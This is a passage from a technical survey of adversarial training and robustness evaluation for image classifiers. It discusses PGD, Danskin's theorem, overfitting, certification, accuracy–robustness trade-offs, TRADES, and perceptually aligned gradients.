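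From this they conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients will find much higher maxima than PGD, and that a network robust to PGD will therefore resist all such attacks. They acknowledged that the experiment cannot rule out a much higher isolated maximum. Even 100,000 starts are very few in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and Szegedy and colleagues had already shown that random sampling easily misses harmful directions.

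Small differences in loss can also matter, because a slightly higher loss is enough to change the predicted label of an image near the decision boundary. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues had 93.2% accuracy against one 40-step run, but 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 restarts.

Johnson and Rim found a much bigger difference in an l2 ball. On a standard MNIST network, at an absolute radius of about 0.9, 20 runs of 1,000 PGD steps had a success rate of 9.79%, while AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, reached 28.01%. Most of AutoAttack's components also use gradients, so plain PGD is probably not the strongest gradient-based attack, at least on this network.

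### Danskin's theorem and its gap

In step 6, the program computes the gradient with respect to θ while holding the perturbation fixed. It is not obvious that this is legitimate, because changing θ also changes which perturbation is worst. The usual justification is a theorem that John Danskin published in 1967, in a book on weapons allocation. Let φ(θ) be the worst-case loss on one image, and let Δ*(θ) be the set of perturbations that attain it. When θ moves in a direction h, φ changes at the rate

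$$\varphi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta^*\in\Delta^*(\theta)} h\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)$$

If there is only one worst perturbation δ\*, the gradient of φ is the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, evaluated at δ\*. The worst perturbation shifts as θ changes, but the loss is at its maximum there, so the shift has no first-order effect.

The theorem requires a loss that is differentiable in θ and an exact maximiser, and adversarial training usually has neither. Mądry and colleagues argued that training will almost never land on a point where a ReLU network isn't differentiable. If PGD stops at a local maximum, the theorem can be applied to the part of the ball where that maximum is the highest point, so the update at least lowers the loss at the example PGD found. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem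 does not strictly apply but reports that training works well in practice. However, *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a case where an inexact attack chooses the wrong point, the gradient there is zero, and the weights get stuck.

Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary that a small step against the gradient at any worst perturbation lowers φ. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample. The corollary can fail when two or more perturbations tie for the worst, so even a perfect attack does not guarantee that a small step lowers φ.

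When an image has more than one worst perturbation, a gradient step computed at just one of them can increase the worst-case loss. Suppose there are two, with losses θ₁ + 2θ₂ and θ₁ − 2θ₂, apart from a shared constant. Their gradients are (1, 2) and (1, −2), and the losses tie at θ = (0, 0). A step of size t against the first gradient leads to θ = (−t, −2t), where the first loss has fallen by 5t but the second has risen by 3t. The worst-case loss is the larger of the two, so it rises by 3t, however small t is. By symmetry, a step against the second gradient raises it by the same amount. Danskin's formula gives the same rate of increase, the larger of −5 and 3.

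The published proof of the corollary shows only that φ rises along the gradient, from which it concludes that φ falls in the opposite direction. That inference is valid for a smooth function, but at a kink a function can rise in both directions, as |z| does at z = 0.

In the example, the average of the two slopes, (1, 0), does give a descent direction, since moving to (−t, 0) lowers both losses by t. Latorre and colleagues built a training method on this idea, called Danskin's Descent Direction. Its main step is to collect several adversarial examples for the same input and find the weighted average of their gradients that gives the steepest descent. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes this step and discusses adapting the method to language tasks.

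Exact ties are presumably rare in a real network, but near-ties cause the same problem unless the step is very small. If the first loss starts out larger by γ, the step above lowers the worst case only when t is less than γ/3. PGD finds many peaks of similar height, which suggests that near-ties are common.

Ordinary adversarial training may still work partly because its errors cancel. At (−t, −2t), the second loss is larger, so the next update follows the second slope to (−2t, 0), where the worst-case loss is 2t below its starting value. For losses that are convex in θ, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives a form of Danskin's theorem in which the gradient at any single maximiser is a subgradient. Repeated subgradient steps of suitably shrinking size then approach the minimum. Neural-network losses are not convex, so this is only a plausible explanation.

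The experiments of Latorre and colleagues also leave unclear how much the gap matters. On CIFAR-10, for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (a layer that rescales activations using statistics of the current batch), their method gained robustness faster than PGD training in the early stages and was more stable. PGD training did better for networks with ReLU and batch normalisation, a very common combination, and they say current theory cannot explain this.

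### Two players, two losses

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) argues that the objective also uses the wrong loss for the attacker. Users care whether the label is right, but classification error jumps at the decision boundary and is flat everywhere else, so gradient methods can't optimize it directly. Both the attack and the weight update therefore use cross-entropy. This is sound for the weight update because every misclassified image has a cross-entropy of at least log 2, so lowering the loss lowers an upper bound on the error rate. But the attack only raises that bound, which does not necessarily cause more errors.

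Take a classifier with three classes. At one point of the ball, it gives the true class a probability of 0.40 and the other two 0.30 each. The answer is right, and the cross-entropy is 0.92. At another point, the probabilities are 0.45 for the true class and 0.55 for a wrong one. Now the answer is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.80. An attack that maximises cross-entropy prefers the first point and reports that the network has survived. (With two classes this cannot happen, because the point with the highest cross-entropy is also the one where the true class does worst against its rival.)

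Robey and colleagues instead have the attacker try every wrong class and maximise the margin by which one beats the true class, while the trainer minimises cross-entropy at the resulting point. The game is not zero-sum because the attacker and trainer no longer pursue opposite goals. Trying every wrong class is manageable on CIFAR-10, which has nine per image, but far less so on ImageNet, which has 999. Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), describes the method's robustness on CIFAR-10 as competitive.

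The objection affects the guarantee only for images whose true worst-case cross-entropy is at least log 2, but a network for photographs has many of those. Since the corrected method reaches about the same robustness as ordinary adversarial training, the mismatch seems to have little effect on accuracy under attack.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The most obvious way to save time is to cut the attack to a single step. At small radii this works, because the loss is nearly linear within the ball. At larger ones it can fail completely, as it did for one of the CIFAR-10 networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples at 8/255:

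| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 90.3% |
| FGSM, computed on the network itself | 95.1% |
| FGSM, computed on a separately trained standard network | 53.7% |
| PGD, seven steps | 0.0% |

The network is more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, which is a bad sign. FGSM produces a very restricted set of perturbations, and the network has learned to recognise them instead of resisting them. The third row shows another symptom, since an attack designed for another network does far more damage than one designed for this network, when it should do less.

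In 2020, Wong, Rice and Kolter showed in *Fast Is Better Than Free* that a random start and a slightly longer step make one-step training much more reliable. They also found that it can still fail suddenly, which they called catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero, often within a single pass through the training data, while accuracy under the one-step attack jumps. To catch this, one can periodically run a few PGD steps on a training batch and, if accuracy collapses, stop or go back to an earlier copy of the network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed preventing it with a penalty that keeps the input gradient pointing in similar directions throughout the ball, so that one step lands close to the maximum.

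*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that catastrophic overfitting is more common with l∞ perturbations than with l2 ones. It links the problem to gradients concentrated in a few pixels. The l∞ attack doesn't account for this concentration, because it changes every pixel by the same amount. The paper's remedy still uses a single-step attack but adjusts the norm during training according to how concentrated the gradient is.

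### Other ways to cut the cost

Some methods keep the search but reuse its computation to update the weights. One backward pass can supply the gradients for both the image and the weights. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi et al., 2019) uses this by processing each batch several times in a row and updating the perturbation and the weights together each time. Another 2019 method runs most of the attack through the first layer only.

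Esfandiari, Balu and colleagues (2019), in *A Fast Saddle-Point Dynamical System Approach to Robust Deep Learning*, also do not search for the worst perturbation before each update. Each training image has its own perturbation, which changes gradually alongside the weights, and a penalty that grows whenever the perturbation is too long replaces the projection. They prove that the process converges if the loss is convex in the weights and strictly concave in the perturbation. They note that neural networks do not meet these conditions, so the support for using the method on neural networks is experimental.

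A third group of methods drops the search and penalises the network's sensitivity near each image. These include the gradient penalty and the method of Johnson and Rim (2026), which needs no input gradients. To test whether their method finds the right directions, they took the perturbations AutoAttack found for a standard MNIST network and removed the part along the seven directions the method identifies for each image. The attack's success rate fell from 28.01% to 9.20%. Removing the part along seven random directions in the 784-dimensional image space lowered it only to 25.42%.

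Training with the penalty took 12.7 seconds per pass through the data, about as long as 2.8 PGD steps. Training with 40 steps took 8.7 times as long. One-step methods are still faster than the penalty. Johnson and Rim selected their network from 25 random initialisations, and the time per pass does not include this selection. The network matched PGD training only at small radii.

### Robust overfitting

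Multi-step training can also fail, though more slowly. *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) reports that during adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images peaks and then declines, while robust accuracy on the training images continues to rise. This happened on four image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and with both l∞ and l2 balls. In standard deep learning, by contrast, training for longer than necessary rarely does much harm to test accuracy.

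The decline usually begins soon after the first cut in the learning rate. Mądry and colleagues saw the adversarial loss drop sharply at these cuts and took its steady fall as evidence that training was solving the min-max problem. However, they plotted the loss on training images, where robust overfitting is not visible. The objective averages the worst-case loss over all images the network might be given, and training can lower that loss on the finite set of training images without lowering the overall average.

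The remedy is early stopping, which means regularly attacking a held-out set of images during training and keeping the version of the network that does best on them. Rice and colleagues report that this matched the gains of nearly all the more elaborate methods proposed since PGD training, so a comparison between two methods can be misleading if only one used early stopping. Robey and colleagues report that their non-zero-sum method avoids robust overfitting.

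Adversarial training can fail when the network is too small. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD could end up assigning every image to the same class, even though standard training turned the same networks into useful classifiers.

### Checking a robustness level

The radius ε is the maximum size of the perturbations used in training, but how well the network resists them still has to be measured. An attack can miss a harmful perturbation, so robust accuracy under any attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

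AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, reduces the risk of a weak test by combining four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label. The fourth, the Square attack, uses random search and no gradients, so a masked gradient does not stop it. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The settings are fixed, so researchers cannot choose ones that make the attack too weak against their own defence. AutoAttack can still miss a weakness that an attack designed for a particular defence would find.

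RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce and other researchers started the same year, applies AutoAttack at set radii, such as 8/255 for l∞ and 0.5 for l2 on CIFAR-10. It excludes defences that make the standard attacks unreliable, for example by adding randomness to the network's outputs. Studies of representations have often used simpler tests. Engstrom and colleagues used PGD with 20 steps of size 0.375 and found that 100 steps made little difference. But more steps of the same attack cannot reveal a weakness in the attack itself, so their robust accuracies may be somewhat too high.

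A certificate, unlike an attack, proves that no perturbation within some radius changes the answer. For l2 balls, the best-known method for large networks is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put on a firm footing in 2019. It creates many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and returns the label that the network gives most often. If that label has a probability p above one half under the noise, no perturbation shorter than

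$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Moving the image by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r, and in the worst case the label's probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). This stays above one half as long as r is less than R. The certified region is an l2 ball because Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions.

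With σ = 0.5, a label with a probability of 0.9 has a certified radius of 0.64, and one with a probability of 0.99 has a radius of 1.16. Since p is estimated from noisy copies, the certificate holds only with a stated confidence, and the number of copies limits the radius. Even if 100,000 copies all receive the same label, the largest certifiable radius at 99.9% confidence is about 1.9. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to classify.

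The base network needs training on noisy images, or it will label the noisy copies badly. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) also attacks the smoothed classifier during training, which gives larger certified radii. In both cases the certificate applies to the vote over noisy copies, not to the network's answer on a single image, so it cannot confirm the robustness of an ordinary PGD-trained network.

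## What does a higher robustness level cost in accuracy?

Adversarially trained networks usually classify unaltered images less accurately than standard ones, and the gap widens as the training radius grows. For l2 balls, the usual reference is a set of ImageNet networks from 2020 that Salman and colleagues trained with one fixed schedule at every radius. Their clean accuracies, in per cent, were:

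| ε | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, twice as wide | ResNet-50, four times as wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.79 | 75.80 | 76.97 | 77.91 |
| 0.01 | 69.90 | 75.68 | 77.25 | 78.02 |
| 0.03 | 69.24 | 75.76 | 77.26 | 77.87 |
| 0.05 | 69.15 | 75.59 | 77.17 | 77.77 |
| 0.1 | 68.77 | 74.78 | 76.74 | 77.64 |
| 0.25 | 67.43 | 74.14 | 76.21 | 77.10 |
| 0.5 | 65.49 | 73.16 | 75.11 | 76.52 |
| 1 | 62.32 | 70.43 | 73.41 | 75.51 |
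| 3 | 53.12 | 62.83 | 66.90 | 69.67 |
| 5 | 45.59 | 56.13 | 60.94 | 65.20 |

Radii up to 0.05 lower the ResNet-50's accuracy by about 0.2 points at most, and the wider networks are sometimes slightly more accurate than their standard versions. Differences this small are probably chance variation between training runs. Larger radii clearly reduce accuracy, with the ResNet-50 losing 5.4 points at ε = 1, 13.0 at ε = 3 and 19.7 at ε = 5.

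Bigger networks lose less accuracy. At ε = 5, the ResNet-18 drops by 24.2 points and the widest network by 12.7. Salman and colleagues also trained six other designs at ε = 3, and the drop ranged from 11.3 points for DenseNet-161, the most accurate of them, to 21.4 for ShuffleNet, a small network meant for phones. Nakkiran suggested in 2019 that a robust classifier may have to be more complex than one that is merely accurate. That would explain both this pattern and why the smallest networks that Mądry and colleagues tested learned nothing useful from PGD training.

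The same researchers also trained l∞ versions, which help put the l2 radii in context. An l2 ball of radius 3 contains almost all of the l∞ ball of radius 2/255 and many other perturbations, so, as expected, training against it lowers clean accuracy more. The ResNet-50 has 62.83% clean accuracy at the l2 radius of 3 and 69.10% at the l∞ radius of 2/255. Its clean accuracy falls to a similar level, 63.86%, when the l∞ radius is 4/255.

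Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy but makes the network much more robust. Engstrom and colleagues attacked two ImageNet ResNet-50s with PGD at ε = 3. The standard network's accuracy fell from 76.13% to 0.13%, while that of a network trained at ε = 3 fell from 57.90% to 35.16%. The robust network was therefore 18 points less accurate than the standard one on clean images and 35 points more accurate on attacked ones, but it still lost nearly two fifths of its correct answers under attack.

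The tradeoff was much better on Restricted ImageNet, which merges some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad groups such as dogs, birds and insects. Training at ε = 3 lowered clean accuracy from 98.01% to 92.39% and raised robust accuracy from 4.74% to 81.91%. The network doesn't have to distinguish dog breeds, so it can do without many of the fine details that a perturbation can alter. The accuracy lost at a given radius therefore depends on the task as well as the network.

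### One reliable feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d features are each normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

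With p = 0.95, d = 900 and η = 0.1, a classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time. The sign of a single weak feature is right only 54% of the time, but the average of the weak features has a standard deviation of 1/30, so its mean lies three standard deviations from zero and its sign is right 99.87% of the time. Standard training will therefore rely heavily on the weak features.

An l∞ adversary that moves every feature by 0.2 changes the mean of each weak feature from 0.1y to −0.1y, and the accuracy of their average drops to 0.13%. The same adversary cannot change the sign of x₁, which still matches the label 95% of the time. The classifier that uses only x₁ is therefore robust, but its clean accuracy is nearly five points lower than that of the classifier that averages the weak features.

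No way of combining the features avoids the trade-off. In 5% of clean examples, x₁ does not match the label. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can be wrong on at most a fifth of these, so its predictions must usually follow the weak features when they conflict with x₁. Once the adversary has reversed the weak features, the other 95% of examples look exactly like such conflicts, and the classifier is right on at most a fifth of them. Its robust accuracy is at most 19%. If x₁ matches the label with probability p, a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p).

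The example needs an adjustment for l2 balls. Reversing all 900 weak features takes an l2 perturbation of length 0.2 × 30 = 6, and an adversary allowed a perturbation that large could easily reverse x₁ too. If x₁ took the values +10 and −10 instead, the trade-off would return, because an l2 adversary of radius 6 could reverse the weak features but not x₁. The effect of l2 training on a feature depends on how far apart the feature places the two classes relative to ε, however many pixels it uses.

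### Whether the classes are far enough apart

The classes in this example overlap, so even the best possible classifier makes mistakes. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) argued that image classes do not overlap in this way. If any two images from different classes are more than 2ε apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the class of the nearest image is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust at radius ε. This is because an image moved by at most ε is still within ε of its own class and more than ε from every other class.

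They measured these distances in several datasets. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images with different labels differ by about 0.21 in at least one pixel value, and the usual l∞ radius of 8/255 requires a separation of only 0.063. They concluded that the trade-off comes from training methods, which fail to make networks smooth enough around the images or to keep them smooth around new images. The argument probably extends to l2 balls, because at ε = 3 the classes must be more than 6 apart, a small distance between two 224×224 photographs.

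This shows that a robust and accurate classifier exists, but not how to find it. The nearest-image rule works perfectly only with every image of every class. With a finite training set, comparing photographs pixel by pixel is a poor way to recognise objects. The distances also come from a finite sample, and a larger one could contain closer pairs. Yang and colleagues make a good case that the trade-off is not inherent to CIFAR-10 at ordinary radii, but they leave open how much data and computation it would take to avoid it.

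### How many examples robustness needs

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied a model in which each example is the class centre, yθ\*, plus normal noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. They proved that when the noise is not too large, one training example is enough for an accurate classifier, but the number needed for a robust one grows roughly as √d, whatever the learning method.

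A case with 10,000 coordinates, where every entry of θ\* is 1 and σ is 5, shows why. A simple learner multiplies each training example by its label and uses the average as its weight vector w. With one training example, each weight is 1 plus noise of size 5. This noise mostly cancels when the classifier adds up the coordinates of a new example, so the classifier is right over 99.9% of the time, with an average margin of about 10,000.

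An l∞ adversary with ε = 0.5 subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from this margin. The noise in the weights does not cancel here because the l1 norm sums absolute values. With one training example, the adversary subtracts about 20,300, twice the margin, and robust accuracy is almost zero. Averaging ten examples reduces the noise, so the adversary subtracts only about 7,500 and robust accuracy rises above 99%. Reaching the same accuracy against an l2 adversary with radius 50, which can also change every coordinate by 0.5, takes about 16 examples.

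The extra examples need not have labels. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) prove in *Robust Alignment* that, for this Gaussian model, on the order of √d unlabelled examples can close the gap if a classifier trained on labelled data first guesses their labels.

These accounts differ on what more data would do. In Tsipras and colleagues' example, the trade-off remains even with unlimited data, while in Schmidt and colleagues' example it disappears. An early edition of the leaderboard, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, allows a rough test because it lists one large CIFAR-10 network from 2020 with and without extra training images. At an l2 radius of 0.5, the extra images raised clean accuracy from 90.90% to 94.74% and robust accuracy from 74.50% to 80.53%. At an l∞ radius of 8/255, they raised clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10% and robust accuracy from 57.14%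 to 65.87%.

More data would have helped a standard network too, so not all of the rise in clean accuracy is evidence against the trade-off. Still, a considerable part of the apparent loss of accuracy from robust training on CIFAR-10 was due to having only 50,000 training images. Both explanations can be true, since real images may contain some weak features that a robust model must always give up and others whose robust counterparts it could learn from more examples.

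### TRADES

One can also set the balance between the two accuracies directly, instead of through the radius. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) first split the robust error into two parts. The first is the clean error, the share of images that the network misclassifies without any attack. The second, which they call the boundary error, is the share that the network classifies correctly but for which some point within ε gets a different label. Engstrom and colleagues' standard ResNet-50 had a clean error of 23.87% and a boundary error of 76.00%. Their robust one had a clean error of 42.10% and a boundary error of 22.74%.

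The training method of Zhang and colleagues, called TRADES, gives each part its own term:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[L(\theta,x,y) + \beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here f_θ(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network assigns to x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two lists differ. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The second penalises any change in the answer within the ball, whether or not the answer was correct, so it needs no label. Setting β = 0 gives standard training, while with a very large β a network could do well by giving the same answer to every image, which would make its boundary error zero but leave it useless as a classifier.

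On CIFAR-10 at an l∞ radius of about 8/255, raising β in TRADES from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 88.64% to 84.92% and raised accuracy under PGD from 49.14% to 56.61%. TRADES has a smaller advantage over ordinary adversarial training. When Wang and colleagues retrained models with both methods on CIFAR-10 and tested them with AutoAttack, TRADES gave about 0.9 points more robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy was 3.3 points lower with a ResNet-18 and 2.1 points lower with a larger network. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-18 trained with TRADES had slightly lower clean and robust accuracy. The main benefit of β is that it lets a researcher adjust the trade-off between the two at a fixed radius, and many of the strongest recent models use the TRADES loss.

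### When the ball is too large

At a large enough radius, no amount of data or tuning can eliminate the adversarial loss. If two images with different labels are less than 2ε apart, the point halfway between them belongs to both balls, and the objective requires the network to give it both labels. A network that assigns probability q to one label there can assign at most 1 − q to the other. The average loss at that point is lowest when each label gets probability 1/2, so the two worst-case losses average at least log 2.

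Salman and colleagues describe a simple example in which every pixel is black except one, whose value is 0 for one class and δ for the other. A standard model can separate these classes perfectly, however small δ is. A model whose output doesn't change under perturbations of size ε can't separate them when δ is less than ε. The conflict between robustness and accuracy begins even earlier, once ε reaches δ/2. They use the example to explain why the best radius varies between downstream tasks.

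In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for such failures in real models. They reversed the usual attack by making small changes to MNIST digits that led people to read a different digit, and found that robust networks often kept the old answer. Some of these networks had been proven to keep the same output under any perturbation within the radius, which guaranteed a wrong answer on the altered digits. High robust accuracy at a large radius can therefore indicate excessive invariance, because the usual test counts the original label as correct throughout the ball.

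Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) tried to correct the training objective in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*. In their method, oracle-aligned adversarial training, the oracle is a human observer. Because a person can't judge every perturbation, the method uses LPIPS, a network-based measure of visual similarity, to find perturbations that probably leave the image's content unchanged. For perturbations that may change the content, it relaxes the requirement that the model predict the original label. They aimed at l∞ radii of up to 16/255 on CIFAR-10, but the method also helps at the usual radius of 8/255. RobustBench lists it with 85.32% clean and 58.04% robust accuracy at that radius, compared with 84.92% and 53.08% for TRADES on a network of the same design.

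Label changes probably explain little of the 13 points of accuracy that the ResNet-50 loses on ImageNet at ε = 3, because hardly any two ImageNet classes are that close together. Limited data and network size are more likely causes of that loss.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

Since 2020, most of the progress on CIFAR-10 has come from larger networks and generated training images. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) added 100 million synthetic images, and *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) did better with 50 million from a newer type of generator. These generators are diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise step by step. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues used 300 million in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), and their network still led the l∞ ranking on RobustBench in April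 2026.

| CIFAR-10 model, l∞ radius 8/255 | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* | 100 million | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| *Better Diffusion Models* | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

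Clean and robust accuracy have risen together, which suggests that the early models were not close to a fundamental limit. The leading robust network's clean accuracy is only about a point below that of the standard model in the table, but that standard model is much smaller. The best standard classifiers are now close to 100% on CIFAR-10, so robustness still lowers clean accuracy by around six points. On CIFAR-100, which remains harder, the top model on RobustBench has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy.

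The l2 results are higher because the usual radius of 0.5 is a weaker test. *Better Diffusion Models* raised robust accuracy from the 80.53% reached in 2020 to about 85%, without additional real images. Models trained against an l∞ ball do worse on this test. The best one in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) has 72.03% robust accuracy at an l∞ radius of 8/255 but only 73.68% at an l2 radius of 0.5, less than the l2-trained network of 2020 achieved.

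Huang and colleagues use the diffusion model as a teacher as well as a source of images. They add a loss term that pulls the classifier's representation of each attacked training image towards a frozen diffusion model's activations for the unattacked image with a little noise added. On ImageNet at an l∞ radius of 4/255, this raised one network's clean accuracy from 74.40% to 76.30% and its robust accuracy from 54.34% to 56.42%. The gain seems to depend on what diffusion models learn, because when the researchers replaced the teacher with a similar network trained to classify noisy images, robust accuracy in a CIFAR-10 test fell below that of training with no teacher.

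Scale alone is unlikely to close the gap between robust and clean accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves that relate robust accuracy to network size, the amount of data and the quality of the generated images. The curves rise slowly and level off at about 90%, far below the clean accuracy of standard models. They also showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90% too, because some of the images no longer looked like their original class. The human study was small, and the curves extend well beyond any network trained so far. But if the estimate is roughly right, even the standard radius of 8/255 is too large for about a tenth of CIFAR-10 images.

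### Different radii for different images

One response is to vary the radius between images. Researchers have disagreed about how to treat images the network only just classifies correctly. Some methods give them more weight in training, on the grounds that they determine where the decision boundary lies, while others perturb them less.

Wang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a normal l∞ radius of 8/255. They defined boundary images as those that an attack of only 0.8/255 could turn into errors, and reduced the training perturbation for these images to 0.8/255 or to zero. Robust accuracy hardly changed, and the 0.8/255 perturbation improved clean accuracy. When they instead reduced the perturbation for all the other images, robustness fell sharply.

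They conclude that the network learns nothing general from full-strength perturbations of boundary images, which only make the decision boundary more complicated. A simpler explanation is that an image that fails at a tenth of the radius is unlikely to become robust at the full radius, so nothing is lost by not trying to make it robust there. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

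Their complete method combines weaker perturbations for boundary images with a term that makes the network's predictions vary more evenly between altered copies of the same image. With the ResNet-18, it raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.69% and robust accuracy from 46.74% to 47.94%, and they report a similar tendency for l2 balls. Changes to the training objective rarely improve both figures, but these gains are small compared with those that generated data can bring. In the comparisons that Huang and colleagues compiled, a network trained with a million generated images had robust accuracy 8 points higher and clean accuracy 6.5 points higher than a similar network trained without them.

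## Why do the input gradients of robust models look like objects?

The loss gradient has one entry per pixel, so one can display it as a picture. Tsipras and colleagues did this for standard and adversarially trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. A standard network's gradient looks like noise, while a robust network's traces the edges of the digit or animal in the image. They only scaled the gradients and clipped extreme values for display. Earlier researchers needed extra steps, such as averaging the gradients over many noisy copies of the image, to get a recognisable picture from a standard network.

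Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned. They also use the term for a related effect, in which following the gradient of a class score for a long distance makes the image resemble that class. Many studies test for alignment by checking for this effect.

Input gradients can align with the objects in an image even when the training radius is small. Tsipras and colleagues trained their l2 networks at ε = 0.314 on CIFAR-10 and ε = 1 on Restricted ImageNet. Spread evenly over a Restricted ImageNet image, a perturbation of size 1 changes each pixel value by less than one brightness step.

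### Measuring alignment

The survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) pointed out that claims that robust networks are closer to human vision rested mostly on visualisations. These can mislead because each gradient is usually rescaled to fill the display range. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report an average l1 gradient norm of 3,013 for a standard ImageNet ResNet-50 and 57 for a robust one. On a common scale, the robust gradient would look almost blank beside the standard one.

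They also measured the pattern itself on 10,000 validation images, by correlating the logarithm of the edge strength at each pixel with the logarithm of the gradient's size there. The table gives the correlations in their ImageNet Swin Transformers for the gradient of the class scores and for the gradient of the loss.

| Training | Edge correlation, class scores | Edge correlation, loss |
|---|---|---|
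| Standard | −0.45 | −0.44 |
| Gradient penalty | +0.56 | +0.57 |
| PGD, three steps | +0.56 | +0.57 |
| Edge alignment | +0.61 | +0.39 |

The standard network's gradient is not quite random, since it tends to be largest in flat regions such as sky. The measure counts every edge in the picture, including those in the background, so it does not show that the gradient picks out the object. (The last row comes from an experiment on causation, described below.)

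### Distance to the decision boundary

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, offered a geometric explanation. They define the alignment between an image x and the gradient of a class score Ψ as

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x\cdot\nabla\Psi(x)|}{\|\nabla\Psi(x)\|_2}$$

α(x) is the length of the image x multiplied by the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the image and the gradient. For a linear classifier with no constant term, Ψ(x) = w·x and the gradient is w, so α(x) = |w·x|/‖w‖₂, which is the distance from x to the decision boundary.

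The image x = (0.8, 0.6) has length 1. A linear classifier with weights (4, −3) and no bias has its boundary at a distance of 0.28 from the image, and one with weights (3, 4) has it at 0.96. The greatest possible distance is 1, which requires weights parallel to the image, such as (4, 3). This suggests why small gradients might also be recognisable. A robust classifier needs a large score and a small gradient, and a gradient of fixed length produces the largest score when it points in the same direction as the image.

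Around each image, a ReLU network is a linear function plus a constant. Etmann and colleagues proved that the estimated distance from an image to the decision boundary of such a network is at most the alignment plus a term that depends on these constants. The alignment here uses the gradient of the difference between the highest and second-highest class scores. If that term is small, a network whose boundaries are far from the images must have aligned gradients.

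To test this, they trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned ResNet-50s on ImageNet, using gradient penalties of different strengths instead of adversarial training. The median alignment rose with the median distance to the boundary on both datasets, but on MNIST it levelled off once the median estimated distance reached about 2.4, where the constants began to make up much more of the score.

The results for single images were less favourable: distance and alignment correlated closely on MNIST but not visibly on ImageNet. The median of x·∇Ψ on ImageNet was close to zero, so the gradient resembled the photographic negative about as often as the photograph. The theory therefore explains a difference between networks, but not which photographs have aligned gradients. It also predicts a gradient that matches the whole image, including broad areas of brightness, whereas the gradients of robust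 networks follow edges.

### The gradient of the data's log-density

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, compared the classifier's gradient with the distribution of natural images instead of with a single image. If p(x) is the probability density of images, the gradient of the log-density is

$$\nabla_x \log p(x)$$

The gradient of log p(x) with respect to the image x points in the direction that increases the image's probability fastest. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s in every coordinate, it equals (μ − x)/s², which points from x towards the mean. Statisticians call this gradient the score, but it is unrelated to a class score.

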